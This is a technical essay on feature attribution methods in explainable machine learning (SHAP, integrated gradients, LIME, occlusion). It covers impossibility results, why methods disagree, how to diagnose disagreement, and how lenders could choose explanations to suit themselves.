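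### From linear models to nonlinear ones

The main objection to model recovery is that people use attribution methods on complicated models, and success on a linear model may not predict success on those. For example, for the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives 0.16, and integrated gradients without its final multiplication gives 0.5. Yet all three methods recover every linear model perfectly, as would a useless method that ignored the input and always returned the gradient at the same arbitrary point.

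*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) acknowledges this about its own tests on simple models. It uses them to reject bad methods early, on the grounds that a method that fails on a simple task is very unlikely to succeed on a complex one. This is sensible as long as people agree on the right answer for the simple model. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that researchers have to define that answer separately for each class of model.

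Criteria for a correct attribution can disagree even for linear models. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise alone, and the model x₁ − x₂ subtracts the noise to recover the signal. Model recovery requires the scores (1, −1), which are also the gradient. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, instead count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that standard the gradient is wrong, because x₂ is not associated with the signal and should score zero.

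In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) had also argued that explanation methods should work on linear models before anyone trusts them on deep networks. Like Clark and colleagues, they wanted scores to identify the signal in the data rather than the model's weights. They designed PatternNet and PatternAttribution to do this correctly for linear models.

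Clark and colleagues later tested 16 methods, including PatternNet and PatternAttribution, on small images containing T- and L-shaped figures. These two methods did well on the one linear task but not on most of the three nonlinear tasks. This is fairly direct evidence for the objection, although the test scores a heat map by where the shapes are, and part of a shape may be enough for a network to classify the image.

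## What attribution scores can and cannot reveal about a model

People often use attribution scores to draw conclusions about what a model does at other inputs, but even a correctly computed score may not support those conclusions. For example, a loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that earning more would help, and an engineer who sees a score of zero for a watermark may conclude that the network ignores it.

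The one-feature models f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − 3x² both output 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at an input of x = 1, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in each. But the slope at the input is +1 for the first model and −2 for the second, so raising x slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

Integrated gradients, the Shapley value, occlusion and LIME (with masks and an intercept) all return 1 for both functions. A user who compares these methods finds that they agree perfectly but still doesn't know which way to move the input. Gradient times input distinguishes the two functions, with scores of 1 and −2.

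### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about this problem. They treat the user as running a hypothesis test to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. The user sees only the scores and answers "rising" or "falling", and may choose the answer partly at random.

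The test's sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falling" over all models whose output falls. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "rising" over all models whose output rises. A perfect test scores 1 on both. If someone ignores the scores and tosses a coin, fair or biased, the sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.

The theorem is that if an attribution method is complete and linear, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, whatever rule the user applies to the scores. SHAP with marginal removal and integrated gradients both have these properties. For SHAP, completeness means that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's score must come from its own term alone.

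A looser kind of linearity, in which the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores, would not be enough. Suppose a method gives x₁ the gradient with respect to x₁ and gives x₂ the rest of the total. This method is complete and linear in the looser sense, but its score for x₁ is exactly the slope in x₁.

There are also two assumptions. The first is that the baseline, or some of the data that stands in for it, lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a freely chosen continuation outside it. Piecewise linear functions are rich enough, so sufficiently large ReLU networks are too.

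The proof works like the one-feature example. We start with two models that differ only in one feature's term, so that one rises near the input and the other falls. We then adjust both models outside the neighbourhood, leaving them unchanged inside it, until the prediction minus the baseline prediction is the same for both. Each feature now has the same score in both models, so the user answers "falling" with the same probability p for both. Sensitivity is therefore at most p, and specificity at most 1 − p.

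The models can be simple. For example, a function that rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 11 at x = 0.9, then falls linearly through 1 at x = 1, has a score of 1 and a slope of −100 at the input x = 1.

### What the theorem does not say

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients both do. It doesn't imply that these methods disagree, and its simplest examples are models on which they agree. Sarpong and Commey summarise it instead as showing that no attribution method can "simultaneously satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata", and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. Their description better fits the theorem by Caraker and colleagues about rankings under collinearity, which does show that certain properties are incompatible.

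The proof can also apply to methods that lack completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. Dropping completeness allows the gradient as an attribution method. Occlusion is not complete in general either, but the proof still applies to it because the proof needs only additive models, where occlusion gives the same scores as the Shapley value.

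For a differentiable model with a nonzero slope, the sign of the plain gradient shows whether a small enough increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. SHAP and integrated gradients can get this direction wrong, as the one-feature example shows. But it can be hard to know how small is small enough. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. A user would learn more from the gradient than from integrated gradients about a change of 0.0001, but less about a change of 1.

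*VARSHAP* (2025) attributes SHAP's failure to its dependence on the model's behaviour far from the input, and proposes a local alternative based on variance. This addresses the cause, but scores built only from variances can't show whether raising a feature increases or decreases the model's output, because a model f and its negation −f have the same variance everywhere.

### How often the scores mislead

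One objection is that sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures over a rich class of models, so a single misleading function is enough to ruin them, even if users never encounter one.

How often the attribution score and the slope have opposite signs depends on the model. For a₁x + a₂x², with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, the score is a₁ + a₂ and the slope at the input is a₁ + 2a₂. If the coefficients are independent standard normal draws, the signs differ in about 10 per cent of cases. Adding higher powers of x, with coefficients drawn the same way, raises this towards 17 per cent. In these models, the sign of the score is therefore useful evidence of the sign of the slope, but does not guarantee it.

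Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained networks. The tasks were recourse (finding how a person could change a feature to get a better outcome) and detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, one that should be irrelevant to the prediction. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than random guessing. Nobody had designed these networks to make the methods fail, so the results are better evidence of how the methods perform in practice than the theorem is.

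*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) complains instead that Bilodeau and colleagues assume complicated functions and offer no clear way forward. It presents an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for scores assigned to groups. But the impossibility result concerns whether a sum of individual scores can reproduce what the model does, so it doesn't replace a theorem about inferring local behaviour. The second criticism also seems unfair, because Bilodeau and colleagues do propose an alternative.

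### Asking the model directly

An alternative to attribution scores is to define the task first and then run the model on inputs relevant to it. If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision, the lender can raise the income in the application by various amounts and see whether the decision changes, rather than infer the answer from a score.

An analyst can study a whole neighbourhood of inputs by sampling altered inputs at random. Suppose a lender wants to know what share of small random changes to an application would reverse the decision. About 9,600 runs are enough to estimate this to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however many features there are. Exact Shapley values for ten features, averaged over 100 baselines, take 102,400 runs. Rare behaviour is harder to find. If one change in a thousand reverses the decision, the lender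 needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one reversal.

Querying has drawbacks. Each question needs its own experiment, and an engineer who doesn't yet know what to ask may still want a heat map for ideas. The applicant usually can't run the lender's model at all, but the lender already has to run it to compute attribution scores and could run these queries instead.

### What the user already knows

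The other main objection is that users may know more about their model than the theorem assumes. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that linear models are exempt, because dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives that feature's slope everywhere.

Their theorem also doesn't cover SHAP with conditional removal, which can give one feature credit for another feature's term. This exemption doesn't help when the features are independent, because conditional and marginal SHAP are then the same.

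Even if a model isn't linear, a bound on its curvature can be enough to infer the sign of its slope from an attribution score. Suppose the user of a one-feature model knows that its second derivative never exceeds M in size, and that the input is a distance D above the baseline. The slope at the input is then within MD/2 of the score divided by D. For 4x − 3x², with baseline 0 and input 1, M is 6 and the score is 1, so the slope could be anywhere from −2 to 4. The true slope is −2. If another model had the same score and distance but M was at most 1, its slope would have to be between 0.5 and 1.5, so the user could conclude that it is positive.

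Günther and colleagues build a theory around this dependence on background knowledge. F is the set of models that the user considers possible. Learning the prediction at x leaves only the models in F that make that prediction, and learning the explanation leaves only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of inputs, it rules out at least one combination of outputs on that sample that was still possible after the prediction alone.

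An attribution score can rule out some models and still be uninformative. For example, decision trees are flat except at their splits, so a gradient of zero rules out only trees with a split exactly at the input. For each of those trees, moving the split very slightly produces another tree that gives the same outputs on the sample and isn't ruled out.

The table gives the main results. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and no past default", reported with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same label as the original input. A counterfactual is an altered version of the input that gets a different label.

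| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | Slopes and curvature stay within set limits |
| SHAP, marginal removal | A tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | The model is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The model is a tree of limited depth |
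| Counterfactual found by a search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The model is a tree of limited depth |

An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, because it gives the label for a whole region. The nearest counterfactual is also informative, because every closer input must have the original label. Practical software searches for a close counterfactual but does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

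The result holds for SHAP even though SHAP depends on more than the model's behaviour near the input x. With marginal removal, the scores at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost certainly contains no such input. A deep enough tree can therefore use tiny regions to match any outputs on the sample and still have the required scores at x. A tree with at most K levels has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it may be unable to do both when the sample is large.

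When a model is a sum of one-feature trees, each feature's SHAP score is exactly its term minus that term's average, so by most standards the scores are correct. But they give no information about the model's predictions for other inputs, because each term could jump just above or below the value being explained.

The definition of informativeness counts only what the user can rule out for certain, so a gradient that makes some models much less likely without excluding them isn't informative, even though a user who thinks smooth models are more common could reasonably learn something from it. An explanation also counts as informative if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around the input, provided the region has nonzero probability. Günther and colleagues therefore present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

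Günther and colleagues' theorem is also consistent with the gradient's success at finding the direction of a small change. In that task, the change can be as small as necessary for the given model. The theorem concerns predictions at other inputs, which are always some distance away, and an unrestricted model's output can reverse direction within that distance.

### Many scores instead of one

Günther and colleagues prove that if gradients or SHAP scores are completely uninformative at one input, collecting them at any finite number of inputs is also completely uninformative. This is because a rich enough model can match each explanation by changing its behaviour in a small area, and still produce any outputs on the sample.

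Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines this practice for marginal removal. The paper presents a model on ring-shaped data whose output clearly depends on a feature, even though that feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point. Marginal removal also runs the model on inputs off the ring, and the researchers chose the outputs there so that the contributions cancelled.

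They also found that computing the scores over the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that the features take separately, remedies this. If a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout this larger set, the model doesn't depend on the feature anywhere in it, so discarding the feature is safe. The converse also holds. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently before running KernelSHAP. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average score then means that removing the feature has little effect, even if KernelSHAP estimates the true Shapley values badly.

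This doesn't contradict the negative result, because the exact version uses the scores at every point of the extended support, not just at a finite number of points, and the version for samples concerns average effects. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work.

The test errs on the side of keeping features, which suits someone who wants to avoid discarding anything important. For example, if two features are always equal in real data and the model uses only the first, an analyst could replace the first with the second without changing any prediction on that data. The test would still keep the first feature because it has nonzero scores on the shuffled data.

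### Agreement that doesn't answer the question

In the one-feature example, the methods agreed on the change from the baseline, but the user wanted to know the slope. Methods can also agree that a model uses a feature when the user wants to know whether that feature is related to the target in the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews results on suppressor variables, such as x₂ in the earlier model x₁ − x₂. This variable is unrelated to the target, but the model uses it to cancel noise in x₁. Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can all give suppressor variables nonzero scores.

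These scores describe the model correctly, since it does use the suppressor. But they could mislead a medical researcher looking for measurements associated with a disease. Running a second or third method from the list would make the researcher more confident without improving the conclusion. Agreement between methods is useful for checking software or whether a result depends on an arbitrary setting, but it doesn't establish that the score measures what the user wants to know.

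### Choosing by the task

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* warns against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. Günther and colleagues accept many of the criticisms, but mainly as guidance for research. They also think that uninformative explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. This seems right when a person can check a suggestion before acting on it. The stakes are higher for an applicant who may spend a year changing the wrong thing because of misleading advice than for an engineer who loses an afternoon to a misleading heat map.

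Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to measure how useful an explanation is for a specific decision. The analyst lists the possible actions and states of the world, and assigns a value to each combination. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one is worth 0.5 either way.

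The first step is to calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from using the patient's data instead of treating every patient the same. In data from hospital records and chest X-rays, the gain was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the value without the data. If this gain is close to zero, no explanation method can help much, so there is little point in comparing them.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for this ideal decision-maker, because the software computes it from data and a prediction that the decision-maker already has. But real doctors, unlike the ideal decision-maker, don't know exactly how the data relate to the disease, so an explanation may help them use information they would otherwise miss.

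They then compared how much four kinds of explanation each revealed about the disease on their own. Similar patients with the same predicted label, and similar patients with a different one, were both more informative than LIME or SHAP scores. All four revealed much less than the full data. Guo and colleagues caution that this order may not match how much each explanation helps in practice. Measuring that requires an experiment in which people make the decision with and without the explanation. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

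## Whether disagreement means error or different questions

Ancona and colleagues use their investment example, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, to separate the question of where an investor should put the next dollar from the question of which investment produced more of the final total. For the first question, the gradient correctly ranks x₂ above x₁. For the second, gradient times input correctly ranks x₁ above x₂, because x₁ produced 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars (the paper misprints the contribution of x₂ as 1,000 instead of 10,000).

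The rankings differ even though this model is linear, the case in which Ancona and colleagues say the two tasks converge. Linearity does allow contributions to be converted into gradients, by dividing each contribution by the amount invested.

The example suggests a general argument that disagreement between attribution methods is harmless. Each method computes a definite quantity, and methods with different settings compute different quantities, which answer different questions, so the answers can't conflict. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, come close to this view when they list "XAI methods can be wrong" among the misconceptions of explainable AI (XAI). They argue that a simple explanation can't capture every aspect of a complicated model, so each method describes one aspect and neglects others. Sarpong and Commey similarly write that asking which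 of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

The argument works for the investor, but it needs several conditions that often fail in practice.

### When a method misses its own target

Some of the disagreement users see is error. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are exactly (1, 1), but software often estimates such values by sampling random orders. In each order, the feature added last gets 2 and the other gets 0, so with 25 orders each score has a standard error of 0.2. One run might return (1.2, 0.8) and the next (0.8, 1.2), which reverses the ranking even though both runs estimate the same values. LIME can be even less stable, as Tan and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed.

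Analysts can also choose different settings when they are trying to estimate the same quantity. In the earlier model f = x₁, the conditional Shapley value of the unused feature x₂ is r·x₂/2, where r is the correlation between the features. At x₂ = 2, an analyst who estimates r as 0.8 reports a score of 0.8, and one who estimates it as 0.5 reports 0.5. Each score is correct for the r used to compute it, but the features have only one true correlation, so at least one analyst's score is wrong.

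A method's name may not identify the quantity it estimates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares the value functions researchers proposed with those their algorithms estimate. Besides the known mismatch in KernelSHAP, the paper's description suggests one in the original TreeSHAP, although its table lists TreeSHAP as matching its conditional definition. TreeSHAP estimates conditional averages from the training rows that reach each leaf, and a tree holds no information about a feature it never splits on. Such a feature therefore scores zero, even if its conditional Shapley value is 0.8. The zero is correct as a marginal score and wrong as a conditional one, so whether it is an error depends on which was intended.

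Epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT are a different case, because their scores can depend on how the network is implemented. The scores are still definite for a given network, but a loan applicant, for example, has no reason to care about its implementation. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, makes a related distinction between "diagnostic" explanations, which expose a model's inner mechanisms, and explanations that make its output understandable. Yao argues that different types of explanation need different standards of evaluation.

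### Questions that someone would ask

The claim that different quantities answer different questions has support in the philosophy of science. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) applies Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory of explanation to machine learning. In this theory, an explanation answers a why-question, and context determines which alternatives to contrast with the outcome and what counts as relevant. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of work in philosophy and the social sciences, reports that people ask why one event occurred rather than another, though they often leave the alternative unstated.

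In attribution, the baseline prediction usually serves as Q. Two baselines therefore give two contrasts, so it is unsurprising that their scores differ. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* treats this as an advantage, since varying the baseline can support different scientific questions. The 2017 review also cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's requirement that P and Q have largely similar histories, which makes their differences easier to see. By that standard, a similar applicant who got the loan is a good baseline for a rejected applicant, while a black image is a poor baseline for a photograph.

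Not all philosophers accept the contrastive view. John Worrall objected that it doesn't apply to scientific explanation and that van Fraassen's context and relevance relations add needless complexity. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubted that causal explanations are always contrastive and suggested that traditional theories could handle contrasts anyway. Neither objection matters much here, because a score measured from a baseline is a comparison by construction, whatever is true of explanation in general.

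Methods can disagree even when they explain the same contrast. For x₁²·x₂, integrated gradients gives (4/3, 2/3) and the Shapley value gives (1, 1), though both account for why the output is 2 rather than 0. Integrated gradients measures how much each feature contributed as both moved steadily from baseline to input, while the Shapley value measures how much each contributed on average over random orders of adding the features. We could call these answers to different questions, but if a question may simply describe the calculation, then any calculation answers one, even a program that returns the digits of π as scores.

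The claim that attribution methods answer different questions is informative only if someone could ask each question without knowing the method. The gradient meets this condition because people ask what a small change would do, and occlusion meets it because people ask what would have happened without a particular feature. The Shapley value meets it when someone has to divide a total, such as a bonus pool, but most people who ask why a model rejected them aren't trying to divide a total.

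Kumar and colleagues develop this objection by reading SHAP scores as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1 and its average is 0.3, the question compares f(x) with a value the classifier never outputs. The Shapley value also averages many contrasts, one for each set of features already present. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this average is a sensible summary, because people find some contrasts much more meaningful than others.

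Their illustration, adapted from Lipton, is a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton holds that temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. Suppose a model outputs 1 for long wings, and a beetle at the right temperature has both mutations. With a baseline of zero for all three features, the Shapley value assigns 2/3 to temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, while occlusion assigns 1 to temperature and 0 to each mutation. Occlusion matches Lipton's preference exactly, while the Shapley value matches only the ranking.

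If the beetle has only the first mutation, both methods give that mutation and temperature equal scores. Lipton would still prefer temperature, but that preference depends on what all long-winged beetles have in common, and comparing this beetle with a baseline can't show that.

These cases show that a score can be useless, but they don't show that it is false. Freiesleben and König accept this, since they insist that every method needs a purpose and advise discarding any technique nobody can think of a use for. The different-questions argument can therefore explain why two scores don't contradict each other without giving a reason to want either one.

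### Two meanings of "mattered"

Users often ask which feature mattered, but that question may have no single precise meaning. Suppose a lender approves anyone who either passes three checks or has no debts. An applicant with debts passes all three checks and gets the loan.

In one sense the debts did not matter, because passing the checks guarantees approval with or without them. If all four facts are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, the marginal Shapley value is about 0.23 for each check and −0.27 for the debts, so the debts have the largest score in absolute terms. This score is also correct in a sense, because learning about the debts makes approval less likely until we know that the applicant passed every check.

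*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals occur for yes/no functions with any number of variables. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of facts that guarantees the prediction, and shows that irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. The proof is a good reason not to use Shapley values to judge what guaranteed an outcome, but "refutation" is too strong a word unless Shapley values could have measured nothing else. A user who asks which features mattered could mean either relevance in this sense or what Shapley values measure, and many users would not know they had to choose.

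### Whether attributions explain at all

The argument so far has assumed that an accurate answer to a question is an explanation. Some critics say that attribution methods give false accounts of how a model works and so explain nothing. Sullivan (2024) replies in *SIDEs* that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law assumes that particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the result. By leaving them out, the law correctly shows that they make no difference.

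Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its designers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the designers later removed the assumption. Both models contain a falsehood, but only the Dutch one distorted a factor that affected the answer. Sullivan finds that leading feature importance methods are prone to this kind of failure.

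The test is useful for linear surrogates. When a network is nearly linear, a linear fit leaves out very little that affects the prediction. When a model outputs 1 only if three features are all present, a linear fit leaves out that joint requirement, which is the main thing to know about the model. An occlusion score, by contrast, is an exact fact about two outputs, and it is a distortion only if someone presents it as a description of the whole model.

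Fleisher (2023) is more optimistic and argues that treating explanations as idealised models can "partially alleviate" the disagreement problem. The qualifier "partially" seems right, because two simplified models of one system can differ by isolating different patterns, as a road map and a rainfall map do, but a reader still needs to know which pattern each one shows. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that the engineers who design explanation methods build in their own assumptions about which explanations exist and are valid.

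### Readers who see one question

Readers rarely know which question an attribution answers. One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed accepted that raw scores differ between methods, but still expected the methods to agree on the most important features and their order, "for me to derive consistent insights". The investment example shows that this expectation can fail even for a linear model.

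In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network that predicts reoffending. In 68 per cent of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent.

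In about a third of the responses, participants favoured a method for its theory or publication date. In another third, they favoured the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23 per cent they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. One participant gave a reason based on what the method measures, objecting that a gradient holds only very close to the input. But the study gave participants no decision to make, so the task gave them no basis for preferring one question over another.

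Their accounts of daily work are therefore more informative. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their work, seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested metrics such as fidelity. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork in which project managers judged a model useful because its top features matched their business intuition. People who choose between explanations this way will mostly confirm what they already believe.

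### Explainers with a stake

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, accept much of the harmlessness argument but draw the opposite conclusion. They agree that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. Sanity checks can rule out unreasonable methods, but they can't show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct, just as nothing shows which of two clusterings of a dataset is more correct.

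In what Bordt and colleagues call a cooperative context, such as debugging, a variety of explanations can help because everyone wants the most useful answer. A bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue is in an adversarial context, where this variety lets the bank choose the method, the settings and the reference data. The bank also controls the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's prediction from a tree-based income model. SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the ninth feature highest.

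A lender can do this without stating anything false. Suppose its credit score is one point per 10,000 dollars of income, minus 3 points if the applicant is over 60. A 65-year-old who earns 40,000 dollars gets 1 point.

| Baseline applicant | Baseline's points | Score of income | Score of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, earns 60,000 | 6 | −2 | −3 |
| Aged 65, earns 60,000 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The model is additive, so integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value agree on each row. The second row is more useful for getting a loan next time, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi recommended matching the applicant's age. The applicant needs the first row to contest the decision as age discrimination. Freiesleben and König draw the same distinction for counterfactual explanations. A lender worried about lawsuits has a reason to send the second row. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals,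 Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) surveys the strategies that explanation providers could use to benefit from disagreement.

One reply is to disclose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one canonical attribution. If the lender disclosed that its baseline age was also 65, an expert would see why age scored zero, but the applicant might not. *Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper, proposes a record that contains answers to several legitimate questions about the same decision and keeps their differences visible. For this applicant, the record would contain both rows.

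A regulator could also fix the method and baseline in advance, so that the lender couldn't choose them after seeing the scores. But the lender would still control the model. Frye and colleagues showed why this matters by retraining an income model so that its marginal score for sex fell to zero while its predictions barely changed. Freiesleben and König answer that someone may fool SHAP or LIME but not every technique all the time, which is reassuring only if an outsider can run the other techniques. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner with such access would do better to test the decisions directly, in this example by changing the applicant's age and seeing whether the score changes.

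### Diagnosing one disagreement

One way to check whether either of two sets of scores contains an error is to match the methods' settings one at a time. The table shows this for x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2). The first tool returns the gradient, (4, 1), and the second returns a Shapley estimate from 25 random orders, (1.2, 0.8).

| Check | What the analyst finds and changes | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|---|
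| Output | Both explain the model's raw output | (4, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Feature units | Same features, but the first tool's scores are per unit of input; multiply by distance from the baseline | (4, 2) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Baseline | Both now use (0, 0) | (4, 2) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Removal operation | The second tool sets removed features to the baseline, so neither uses draws from data | (4, 2) | (1.2, 0.8) |
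| Neighbourhood | The first tool measures slopes only at the input; average them along the line from the baseline | (4/3, 2/3) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Allocation rule | The first tool now divides the interaction by degree; switch to equal shares | (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Sampling | Raise the second tool's sample from 25 orders to 10,000 | (1, 1) | About (1, 1) |

No part of the gap remains unexplained, so neither tool has a bug. Some of the gap came from sampling error in the second tool's original scores, and the rest came from choices.

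Some of the checks are easy to get wrong. Two tools may explain the same class, but one explains its raw score and the other its probability. One may score pixels and the other regions, or one may show absolute values and the other signed ones. The list of features also matters. Kumar and colleagues show that under conditional removal, adding an exact copy of a feature can change the scores of the others. For the model x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with independent features that average zero, each feature scores 1/2. Adding a copy of x₂ raises the score of x₁ to 2/3 and gives x₂ and its copy 1/6 each.

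For epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT, the rule for passing scores back through the layers counts as part of the allocation rule. The sampling check takes the least work and can come first. If two runs of the same tool differ as much as the two tools do, sampling variation may explain the whole disagreement.

Sarpong and Commey propose a shorter protocol. The researcher checks that the methods explain the same output at the same feature granularity, compares their value functions and baselines, and measures each method's approximation error. If all of these match, the researcher reports that the methods "substantively" disagree. The protocol has no step for the path, the neighbourhood or the allocation rule, so it would classify integrated gradients and the Shapley value as substantively disagreeing on x₁²·x₂, although neither is in error. This omission is easy to fix, because their reporting checklist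 already includes the path and the perturbation distribution.

They also state as a principle that a disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model", but it usually reflects both. If gradient times distance and integrated gradients differ for a one-feature model with the same baseline, the model must be nonlinear, because the two methods agree on linear models. Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as a difference that comes from the choice of removal operation or the treatment of interactions, so two exact methods that shared every choice would give the same attributions.

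The size of each step in the table depends on the order of the checks, for the same reason that a feature's contribution depends on when it is added. The procedure therefore identifies the choices that separate two methods but doesn't give each choice a unique share of the gap. If a gap remains after all seven checks, at least one tool has a bug or a hidden setting. Running both tools on a function with known scores, such as x₁·x₂, is a quick way to find out which.
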